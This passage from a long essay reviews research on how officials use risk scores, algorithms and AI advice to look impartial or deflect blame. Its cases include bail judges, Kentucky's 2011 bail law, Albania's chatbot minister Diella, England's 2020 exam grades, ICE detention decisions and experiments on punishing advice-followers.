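Sociologists and historians described something like this in offices long before chatbots. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter found that replacing judgement with calculation appealed most to officials whose judgement others could challenge. As he put it, "Objectivity lends authority to officials who have very little of their own." French state engineers, who belonged to a secure elite, could rely heavily on discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers faced hostile railways, power companies and rival agencies, and developed increasingly strict rules for weighing the costs and benefits of a dam.

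A defensive calculation can still do some good. In another example Cearns takes from Porter, institutions accused of discrimination adopted quotas and statistical benchmarks partly to protect themselves, and these helped bring women and other outsiders into the workplace. An official's wish to look impartial can make her more impartial, provided others can hold her to the rule when she would rather break it.

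Martha Feldman and James March, in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), tried to explain why organisations collect information they never use, ask for reports after they have made up their minds, and then request more. Organisations do this partly because the person who orders a report seldom pays for it, and because people gather facts in case they need them later. But Feldman and March also argued that gathering information is a signal. In a society that admires reasoned choice, a manager who has visibly consulted the data looks competent, and colleagues cannot easily observe whether she decided well.

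John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued more broadly in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that schools, hospitals and firms adopt the departments and procedures their society regards as rational because doing so brings them support, whether or not the work improves. The organizations keep these procedures partly separate from the work, so that neither interferes with the other. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a firm commissions an econometric analysis for its plans. The analysis can reassure investors and customers even if nobody reads, understands or believes it.

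Both theories predict that organisations will buy AI systems and talk about them, but not that anyone will follow the outputs. A bank could gain its regulator's approval by owning a fraud model that its staff ignore, which would be legitimation without deference. An unread output does not prove that the system is for show, since it may go unread for the more mundane reasons that Feldman and March described. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to find out what people do with the outputs.

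### How judges use risk scores

Esthappan did this with bail judges. In a US pretrial hearing, a judge decides whether to detain a newly arrested person, release them on conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return. Pretrial officers give the judge a score that estimates the risk that the person will flee or be rearrested. The hearings most often last about five minutes, and one judge reported getting the papers only as the case was called.

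Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges by video, for an average of 52 minutes each. They worked in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, and made up 44 per cent of the judges hearing such cases there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings, all in the Midwestern court, and interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers as background.

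The scores came from regression formulas, not from modern AI. Developers chose the inputs, such as age, current charges and earlier failures to appear, and used past cases to decide how much each should count. Three of the four tools also used education or employment. A judge could find out which facts had gone into a score, which is much harder with a large neural network.

Most of the judges knew that the scores could be wrong. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams, pointed out that some of the information came from defendants and that the criminal record might be incomplete. She worried that the formula penalised people for being unemployed or leaving school early, and she found the score useful mainly when it was very high or very low. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. His long record gave him a high score, and the pretrial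 officers recommended the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring, but she refused.

Judges cited scores in public despite such doubts. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a judge announcing, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify a decision a victim opposed. If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, he could reply that the statute and the score guided the court. When a score was politically awkward, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

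Judges had more reason to be cautious about releasing people than about jailing them. Judges in the South described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. A judge may end up in the news if someone they release commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless person is in jail. Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores when it helped them and otherwise ignored them, and that this made harsh decisions look legitimate.

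The evidence for selective use is better than the evidence that it favoured harshness. In Hall's example, the decision was more lenient than the victim wanted. While Esthappan was watching, Judge Garcia detained a man with a low score, but she did so because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, and she had complained months earlier that the formula left weapons out. Someone who generally trusted the score could reasonably do the same, because it didn't take the gun into account. Another judge, Brown, relied on scores most when he had no time to read the file, which is a way to save effort.

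Hall's admission and the ritual opening are therefore the clearest evidence of legitimation. The study does not count how often judges cited scores they agreed with and passed over those they did not, though Esthappan suggests that court transcripts would provide this count. The "despite" formula also shows that scores put some pressure on judges, since a judge who could ignore a score without consequence would not need to explain why she was departing from it.

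A national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, makes it more plausible that judges follow scores they do not accept. In the survey, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 per cent said they always or often decided in line with them. So at least 16 per cent usually decided in line with scores they did not usually agree with. They may have wanted to look legitimate, but they may also have been short of time or had to follow local rules. Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky bears more directly on another motive, protection from blame.

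Two other findings make it unlikely that scores are useful to judges everywhere. Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky sharply increased their use of risk assessments, then reduced it just as sharply when administrators' early support faded. If the scores had made decisions much easier to defend, judges would have had a good reason to keep using them. Judges in Esthappan's study seemed more worried about the political standing of scores in the two counties where bail reform was already publicly controversial. Porter's theory predicts that officials under attack will turn to numbers, but numbers will not help them if their attackers also distrust the numbers.

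### Whether people accept the verdict

Hall expected the score to make his decision easier to accept. Esthappan did not ask the victims whether it had. Psychologists have tested the general idea by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who or what made it.

In *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli showed participants decisions that left women or racial minorities worse off. Participants were less likely to see bias when the decision came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, because they thought an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone, regardless of who they are. Members of the disadvantaged groups reacted the same way. People who read about an algorithm were also less willing to act against the outcome and more inclined to accept the stereotype behind it. This is close to what Boyer's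 theory predicts, since participants saw a disparity that nobody seemed to have wanted.

That belief about algorithms can also have the opposite effect. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), by David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon, reports four laboratory experiments and a larger one inside an organisation. People thought an algorithm's decision about employees was less fair than an identical decision by a manager, because they assumed that the algorithm reduced employees to a few numbers and missed what was particular about their work. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had similarly found that people thought algorithms less fair than managers for hiring and judging performance, though equally fair for assigning shifts.

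These results are consistent if people have different complaints in mind. Someone who fears prejudice may welcome a procedure that ignores who she is, while someone who thinks she deserves better than her record suggests will resent it. Reactions also depend on who would otherwise make the decision, since almost any formula would look good compared with a manager known for favouritism.

People may react differently when they are the ones turned down. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues told people that either an algorithm or a person had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a club. People accepted by an algorithm were less pleased than those accepted by a person, but the source made much less difference to those who were rejected. This suggests that an institution can't do much to soften bad news by attributing it to a machine.

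Most of these studies used short descriptions of decisions, with little or nothing at stake for the participants. A participant who reads that an algorithm rejected more women than men does not lose a job, meet other rejected women or hear from a lawyer. People in two public cases had more time and more reason to object.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot named Diella to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence. It was to oversee public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to private firms. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with a language model from OpenAI and later gave it the face and voice of an actress in traditional dress.

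Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times. His promise had an audience abroad as well as at home, because corruption is a major obstacle to Albania's hopes of joining the European Union. He was in effect claiming ostensive detachment for Diella, since a program has no relatives in the construction business to favour. But the presidential decree that made Rama prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, so a politician was in charge of the supposedly impartial minister. Opposition members refused to take part in the vote on the new cabinet, and one of their leaders called Diella a façade for theft.

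Within months, special prosecutors were investigating the people who had built Diella. According to the Tirana Times, they allege that suspects used threats and violence to make competing companies drop complaints about AKSHI's tenders, so that companies chosen in advance could win. The agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest, though Koha noted at the time that prosecutors had not yet formally charged them. By the following summer, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors were accusing senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) marked Diella's first anniversary by noting the irony that its developer was under investigation for the corruption Diella was supposed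 to prevent.

The allegations concern the agency's contracts, not Diella's output. They still damage the claim that Diella is detached, because its inability to take bribes offers little reassurance if the people who control it are corrupt.

Diella has also had few chances to be impartial. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports a speech, given during preparations for the next year's budget, in which Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella would use more than 40 public registers to assemble each company's documents, and would supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that people would still make the decisions. The economy minister announced a target of the autumn of the following year for bringing AI into procurement, according to the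 agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Rama has meanwhile announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports.

Officials could not have deferred to Diella's verdicts on tenders before it had a system for giving them. The appointment fits Meyer and Rowan's account better, since the government adopted the structure long before it could affect the work. But a government may announce a reform too early in good faith, and a tool that fills in forms from public registers could be useful whatever its title.

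When Rama defended Albania's record in that speech, he relied on older kinds of evidence. He said that contracts negotiated without advance notice had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent the previous year. He also said that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. Porter would have recognised this use of statistics. The figures may be selective, but an opponent can check them, and they describe tenders that people had run.

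### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government closed schools in March 2020 because of Covid and cancelled that summer's exams. In England, many universities offer places on condition that applicants get certain grades in A-levels, the exams pupils take at about eighteen. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. It expected the estimates to be generous, so it used a statistical formula to bring them into line with earlier years' results.

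For a large class, the formula began with the grades the school's pupils had received in that subject in recent years. It adjusted these for the current pupils' earlier exam results, then assigned the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil would struggle to get one, however good she was. The method could not work for very small classes, so pupils in those classes received the grades their teachers had estimated. Private schools had more of these classes, and their pupils gained from the exception.

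When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the Department for Education and chanted against the algorithm. Four days later, the government abandoned the algorithm and let pupils keep the teachers' estimate wherever that was higher.

By the logic of ostensive detachment, people should have readily accepted the formula. It had no personal ties to the pupils, whereas their teachers knew them and had good reason to be generous. Nor was it harsh overall, since it awarded slightly more top grades than pupils had earned in 2019. The teachers' estimates raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, which suggests that Ofqual was right to expect generosity.

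Each pupil, however, wanted to know what grade she would have got, not whether the national distribution looked sensible. The formula used very little information about her, and because Ofqual had published the method, she could see that her grade depended partly on the results of strangers who had sat the exam before her. Newman, Fast and Harmon had found the same complaint among employees, but here a university place was at stake. Treating pupils impartially did not address the complaint.

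The losers could also compare the verdict with another one. For a Zande who doubted the poison oracle, the only more trusted authority was a prince's oracle, which used the same poison. The pupils had an estimate from a teacher who had watched them work for two years. They also received their grades on the same morning, so tens of thousands of people discovered a common grievance together, whereas a defendant with an unfair risk score faces the judge alone. And everyone knew that the government wanted to hold grades down. Once pupils saw the formula as its way of preventing grade inflation, they no longer saw the grades as something nobody had decided. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, still told pupils later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

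## Protection from blame for the person who decides

Johnson blamed the algorithm after the grades had caused a crisis. An official who expects to be able to blame an algorithm may make a different decision. Cover is the reduction in blame that a decision-maker expects, if the outcome is bad, for having followed a recommendation. A judge may want cover even for a release that everyone accepts today, in case the defendant robs somebody next month.

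### A judge's two possible mistakes

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, built a simple model of this incentive. A judge decides whether to require money for a defendant's release. If she does, some defendants pay and go home, and the rest stay in jail. Albright assumes that the decision can harm the judge only through her reputation. If a defendant pays, goes home and then commits a crime or misses court, her reputation doesn't suffer, because she seems to have been right to be strict. If she released him without requiring money, the same outcome makes her decision a visible mistake. Keeping him in jail may also bring criticism, though nobody can prove that it was unnecessary.

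Let *q* be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge if it does. Let *p* be the probability of misconduct if she releases him without payment, and *M* the cost to her of that visible mistake. Money bail then has an expected cost of *qD*, and release without payment has an expected cost of *pM*. She sets money bail when *qD* is less than *pM*, which is the same as

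*D*/*M* < *p*/*q*.

Suppose the judge faces a penalty of 1 for detaining a defendant and 10 for a visible mistake, and money bail keeps half of defendants in jail. Money bail then has an expected penalty of 0.5, so she will release a defendant without payment only if his risk is 5 per cent or less (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). Now suppose that a recommendation to release halves the penalty for a mistake, because she can tell her critics that she followed it. Her threshold rises to 10 per cent. She now releases a defendant with a 7 per cent risk without requiring payment, although she has learned nothing new about him.

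Albright found a setting in which to test whether recommendations influence judges only by informing them. If so, a recommendation that told a judge nothing new would not change her decisions.

### The Kentucky experiment

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge set bail in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The officer had already filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added one. The maximum score was 24. The judge heard only the risk level, which was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

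On 8 June 2011, a law intended to reduce the number of people in jail took effect. It recommended release without payment for all defendants at low or moderate risk, made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and left the checklist unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The cut-off was a lenient policy choice. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without payment. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, but it would have had to set the cut-off at 4 to match what judges were already doing.

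Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, while the checklist stayed the same. The law also required the police to stop making arrests for some minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because a change in whom the police arrested could have been mistaken for a change in the judges' decisions.

The first comparison was with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. After June 2011, release without payment rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, an increase of about 50 per cent from the starting rate of 31 per cent. The comparison would be misleading if something else had affected only one of the groups that June, but their release rates had moved in parallel in the few months before the law.

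Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, whose risks were nearly the same. Those with 13 points now came with a recommendation to release, while those with 14 did not. Release without payment was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before June 2011, when the law took effect, because people with 13 points also had a milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points who were released without payment.

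Some judges, however, may have been reacting to a prediction they had not previously heard, because officers could leave the risk level out of the telephone call before the law but had to include it afterwards. Albright estimated how often this happened from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The "low" label raised the release rate by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges reacted in the same way whenever they heard the label, they must have heard it in about 80 per cent of the earlier calls. The other 20 per cent could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the higher cut-off. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. This range does not allow for chance, and the estimates are rather noisy because they use less than three months of data from before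 the law.

A simpler check avoids that calculation by looking at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero on the checklist. Judges hardly needed to be told that these defendants were low-risk, and had already been releasing 66 per cent of them without payment. After the law, that share rose by 14 or 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants. The recommendation evidently had some effect other than informing judges about who was dangerous.

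### Whether cover explains the change

Albright concludes that the results are consistent with mistakes being less damaging to judges who had followed a recommendation. In an interview with McKay (2025), Albright said that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Other evidence makes this plausible. Albright cites research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest had no bearing on the next defendant's risk, but it may have reminded judges of the possible consequences of a mistake. In New York, judges routinely remarked in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail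 had been inconsistent with the risk assessment.

But nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected, and the recommendation came from a statute. Some judges may have thought that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have felt pressure to follow it. In Albright's model, such pressure would raise *D*, the downside of jailing someone, because a judge who set money bail would be going against the legislature. Doubling *D* from 1 to 2 raises the risk threshold from 5 to 10 per cent, as halving *M* does, so the bail records don't show whether judges felt safer releasing people or less safe jailing them.

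Judges may also have followed the recommendation to save effort, since they had to give an explanation only when they overrode it. A few words were enough, but a judge with several calls to get through may go along with whatever the officer reads out. Even so, judges continued to set money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended against it, which suggests that many of them were willing to give the explanation.

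The recommendation may also have been more informative than Albright's model allows. Judges heard that a defendant was at "moderate" risk, but not how often such defendants missed court or committed crimes. A judge who thought one in three did so might have inferred from the law that the true figure was lower. This explanation is less convincing for defendants with no risk factors and a minor charge, because judges already knew they were among the lowest-risk.

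Even if protection from blame is the explanation, it may have little to do with algorithms. Kentucky's tool was a list of questions with points attached, so judges could use it without trusting a machine they didn't understand. Albright compares it with sentencing guidelines, which legislatures have long used to limit judges' discretion. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that the mistaken recommendation still influenced the actual sentence. An AI system may offer less protection than a statute, because a judge who follows a statute can name the elected body that wanted the result.

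Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's judges used risk assessments less once administrators' support faded. This is a further reason for doubt, because it fits obedience better than protection from blame, since judges could still point to the law and its recommendation. However, a judge may also have expected less protection from a policy that her own administrators no longer defended. Comparing judges who were about to face an election with those who had just won one would be more informative, because both groups had the same law and checklist but the first had more to lose from a mistake.

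### When protection does harm

Protection from blame would have corrected judges' existing bias towards jail in Kentucky, even though it sounds like a way of avoiding responsibility. McKay describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A few days in jail are enough for someone to lose a job, but the judge does not bear that loss.

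In the example above, suppose that misconduct by a released defendant is only five times as bad as a detention, but the judge fears it ten times as much. Halving that fear would then move her threshold to the right place. We don't know whether this happened in Kentucky, because Albright measured bail decisions and not what the additional people did after their release.

A recommendation can also make decision-makers too cautious. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against advice. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a test, and missing the disease is 9 times as bad as ordering a needless test. She should order the test when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Now suppose an AI system recommends the test, and missing the disease after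 ignoring the system would also lead to complaints and investigations that are 10 times as bad for her as a needless test. She will then order the test whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5 per cent.

If she has examined the patient, taken the system's advice into account and arrived at 7 per cent, she will order a test that she thinks unnecessary. The expected harm to the patient would be 0.63 without the test and 0.93 with it, but the penalty raises her expected loss from skipping it to 1.33. What she learned from examining the patient therefore doesn't affect her decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can be worse than none when the penalty is very large and the system has much less information than the person it advises. Without the penalty, advice that people interpret correctly can never make their decisions worse on average.

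The system's designer can reduce the damage by having it recommend the test less often or answer "don't know" in borderline cases, where the doctor's own knowledge is most likely to matter. Withholding a risk score can also help, even though it gives the doctor less information, because she may read a high score as a recommendation. This also complicates the Kentucky comparison, because a judge who heard the word "moderate" before 2011 may already have taken it as a weak recommendation to release.

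McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the penalty. The social one is that an audit, a lawsuit or a hostile newspaper could impose it. The other, which fits the same equations, is loss aversion: a person compares her results with what would have happened had she followed the advice, and minds losses more than she enjoys equal gains. If she counts such losses double, missing the disease after ignoring the system feels like a loss of 18 instead of 9, and her threshold falls to about 5 per cent even with nobody watching. People may therefore follow recommendations too closely because they would blame themselves, which is not cover in the sense used here.

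### Immigration officers and their supervisors

At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the change went the other way. Its officers use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain or release immigrants. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then altered it so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

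Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. If a release recommendation protected them from blame, that protection was usually not enough to get them to follow it. ICE officers also have less independence than judges. They answer to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule a release once the tool stopped recommending any. An officer who goes against the tool may therefore get in trouble the same day, even without a public scandal. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they so rarely overrode a recommendation to detain.

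The officers may also have influenced the tool. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) presents evidence that they began to depart from its recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump's inauguration, and that this led to the change in June. *The Human Factor* likewise connects ICE's edits to its algorithm with its users' circumstances and political preferences. On this account, the change partly built the officers' existing practice into the tool. It may still have protected them from blame, since an officer who wanted to detain someone could now always say that the tool had not recommended release, but it would be misleading to call all of this deference.

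The sudden drop in June suggests that the altered tool had its own effect. But ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time, and Hausman could not determine how much of the drop came from the scores and how much from the recommendations. Kentucky is better evidence on that question because its checklist did not change.

### Safety in following others

People can also protect themselves from blame by doing what others do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager worried about his reputation.

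In Scharfstein and Stein's (1990) model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful private information about whether the investment will pay off, or dumb, with information that is only noise. Neither knows which type he is, and employers judge both by their choices and the results. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that the second manager can end up copying the first even under weak assumptions.

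Suppose everyone initially gives the investment a 60 per cent chance of success, and a manager's private information is correct 70 per cent of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests. Anyone who sees this will raise their estimate to about 78 per cent. The second manager gets bad news, which cancels the first manager's good news and brings his own estimate back to 60 per cent. Investing is still more likely than staying out to make him look right, so he invests. If a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, his employer will lose money on average and would have preferred him to stay out.

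Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers to make some of the same mistakes. If they do, then when two managers are wrong together, employers may conclude that both were unlucky. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums this up as "share the blame". Ottaviani and Sørensen found that shared mistakes strengthen the temptation to copy but are necessary only in special cases. Herding usually requires only that the first decision has changed the odds.

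An AI recommendation could replace the first manager's decision if employers can see it. If many hospitals use the same system, their doctors will also tend to be wrong about the same patients, and each can say that the others made the same mistake. But this protection depends on what employers think of the system. If everybody had known that the first manager was guessing, they would have learned nothing from his investment. The second manager's bad news would then have lowered his estimate from 60 to 39 per cent, and he would not have invested. So even a manager who cares only about his reputation has no reason to copy a system that his employers think is worthless.

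### How common defensive decisions are

The best evidence that officials often put their own safety first comes from a survey in which managers admitted doing so. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive, meaning that they had chosen something other than the best option for the organisation to protect themselves. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 per cent said that at least half had been defensive.

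The paper, whose title abbreviates "cover your ass", begins with managers who have already made a decision and then hire consultants to take the blame if it goes wrong. An AI system could do the same for less money.

However, the survey did not ask about algorithms, and many of the decisions it counted have little to do with protection from blame. Of the examples managers gave, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict and another 19 per cent were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague whom he expected to damage the team, because he wanted to avoid a confrontation. An algorithm's recommendation to move the colleague might have helped him, but mainly by making the decision impersonal, as a diviner did for a man choosing where to build his house. Other managers attributed their decisions to a shortage of staff.

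These figures come from managers' reports about themselves. Artinger and colleagues think the figures are too low, since people tend to underreport such behaviour and a senior manager who feared the results may not have passed on the survey invitation. Managers whose teams reacted to failure by looking for somebody to blame reported more defensive decisions. This is consistent with wanting protection, though a survey cannot show that the blaming came first. *Coping with Uncertainty* (Artinger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 315 managers responded to imaginary situations. They were more likely to choose the personally safer option when people in the team did not feel safe to take risks or speak openly and the team's leader also lacked what researchers call authenticity.

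Managers often named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, but those whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more defensive decisions than other managers. Artinger and colleagues suspect that politics was a scapegoat for the managers' own caution.

### Evidence from current AI

Kentucky's checklist is far simpler than the AI systems that institutions now use, and experiments have not yet settled whether newer systems give the same protection. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received advice in words from an AI system whose workings they could not see. Kentucky was useful because it allowed a comparison between an explicit recommendation and a bare probability, which the paper leaves to future research.

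Other experiments concern a pressure against using AI as protection from blame, which is the worry that relying on it will look bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers labelled images, then could change their answers after seeing suggestions from an AI model that they knew was right 85 per cent of the time. A personnel specialist's evaluation affected whether they would be rehired, so they had a reason to care how their use of AI looked. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes a similar task in which pay depended only on correct answers. It proposes that worry about other people's opinions helps to explain why people with AI advice often perform worse than one would hope. A worker paid for her judgement may not want to be seen relying on a machine's, whereas a judge accused of acting on a whim may want to show that she relied on something other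 than her own judgement.

Doctors may worry about being blamed whether they reject an AI's advice or follow it. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 people who treat patients with several long-term conditions. Three were concerned about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation, while two thought that a record of the system's advice could help them justify a treatment. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* also feared legal trouble if they disagreed with a system, for example one that flagged a patient as a suicide risk. But one psychiatrist said that if a psychiatrist trusted the system and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

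In American experiments, mock jurors have been more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The law is less clear, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has only just received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Until courts decide more such claims, a doctor who wants to protect herself cannot be sure whether to agree with the system. The review suggests that, whether or not she agrees, she write down reasons for her decision other than the system's advice.

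## Whether blame moves from people to machines

A doctor who follows an AI system to avoid blame is predicting how other people will react, and she may be wrong. Researchers have tested such predictions by staging or describing a harmful decision, changing who took part in it, and asking other people to assign blame or punishment. They did this first with human delegates and later with machines.

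### Handing a decision to a person or a die

Machiavelli advised princes to let others carry out their unpopular measures. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this advice on groups of four students in Zurich. One student, the dictator, could split 20 points equally, or take 9, give 9 to a partner and leave the other two with 1 each. He could also let the partner choose. One of the two losers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

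Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. Those who delegated to a partner who then chose it lost only 1.31, while the partner lost 3.96. The dictators seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent of them delegated when recipients could punish and only 17 per cent when recipients could not. When other students played the game for ten rounds, recipients did not punish delegation more as they gained experience, and the dictators delegated more often.

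In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, he lost 2.98 points as punishment, compared with 4.64 if he had chosen the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die reduced his punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a human partner had reduced it by more than two-thirds.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people divide responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose the losers initially thought an unfair split was 30 per cent likely, and the dictator delegates to a partner who is unfair 40 per cent of the time. Delegating adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an unfair split, and the partner's unfair choice adds the remaining 60, so the dictator bears a seventh of the responsibility. If he uses a die instead, he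 should bear all of it, because a die cannot be responsible. But the losers let him off part of the punishment.

Delegation can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision-maker made the choice but could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the news.

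An AI system is like the die in that nobody can usefully punish it, but like the partner it can assess a case and give reasons. The Zurich results therefore do not show how much people will blame it. In addition, most institutions use AI for advice and leave the final choice to a person.

### Acting on selfish advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested advice of this kind with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what each decision-maker had read and done. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker.

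Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice and 4.34 punishing one that followed selfish advice, about a fifth less. It made no difference whether the advice came from AI (4.33) or a person (4.35). Each participant judged both cases, so anyone who cared who wrote the advice could easily have punished the two differently.

The protection was small, since following selfish advice saved the decision-maker about 3 points on a choice that had earned him an extra 40. Advice could also leave the decision-maker worse off, because participants spent 6.12 points punishing people who acted selfishly after reading generous advice.

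Participants also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for AI. Participants therefore assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser, but they did not punish decision-makers less for following a human than for following AI. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and a gap of two points may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish.

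The experiment may overstate how much protection a chatbot gives someone at work. Its decision-makers had not asked for advice and could not reword a question until they got the answer they wanted, as a chatbot user can. Participants might have been less forgiving if they had suspected a decision-maker of doing this, much as the Azande ridiculed an accuser who could not show that he had consulted the oracle properly.

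### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that working with AI increases a person's responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people imagined a bank where an employee processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. The team made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault.

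In the first study, 302 participants imagined that they were the employee. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave themselves 47.8 points of responsibility if their teammate was an AI system and 40.8 if it was a person. In the second, 602 participants judged somebody else as the employee. When the team had falsified customers' finances, they gave the employee about 65 points if the teammate was AI and 51 if it was a person. The gap was nearly as large when the team had only put the wrong file numbers on applications. In all four studies, the difference was between 7 and 14 points.

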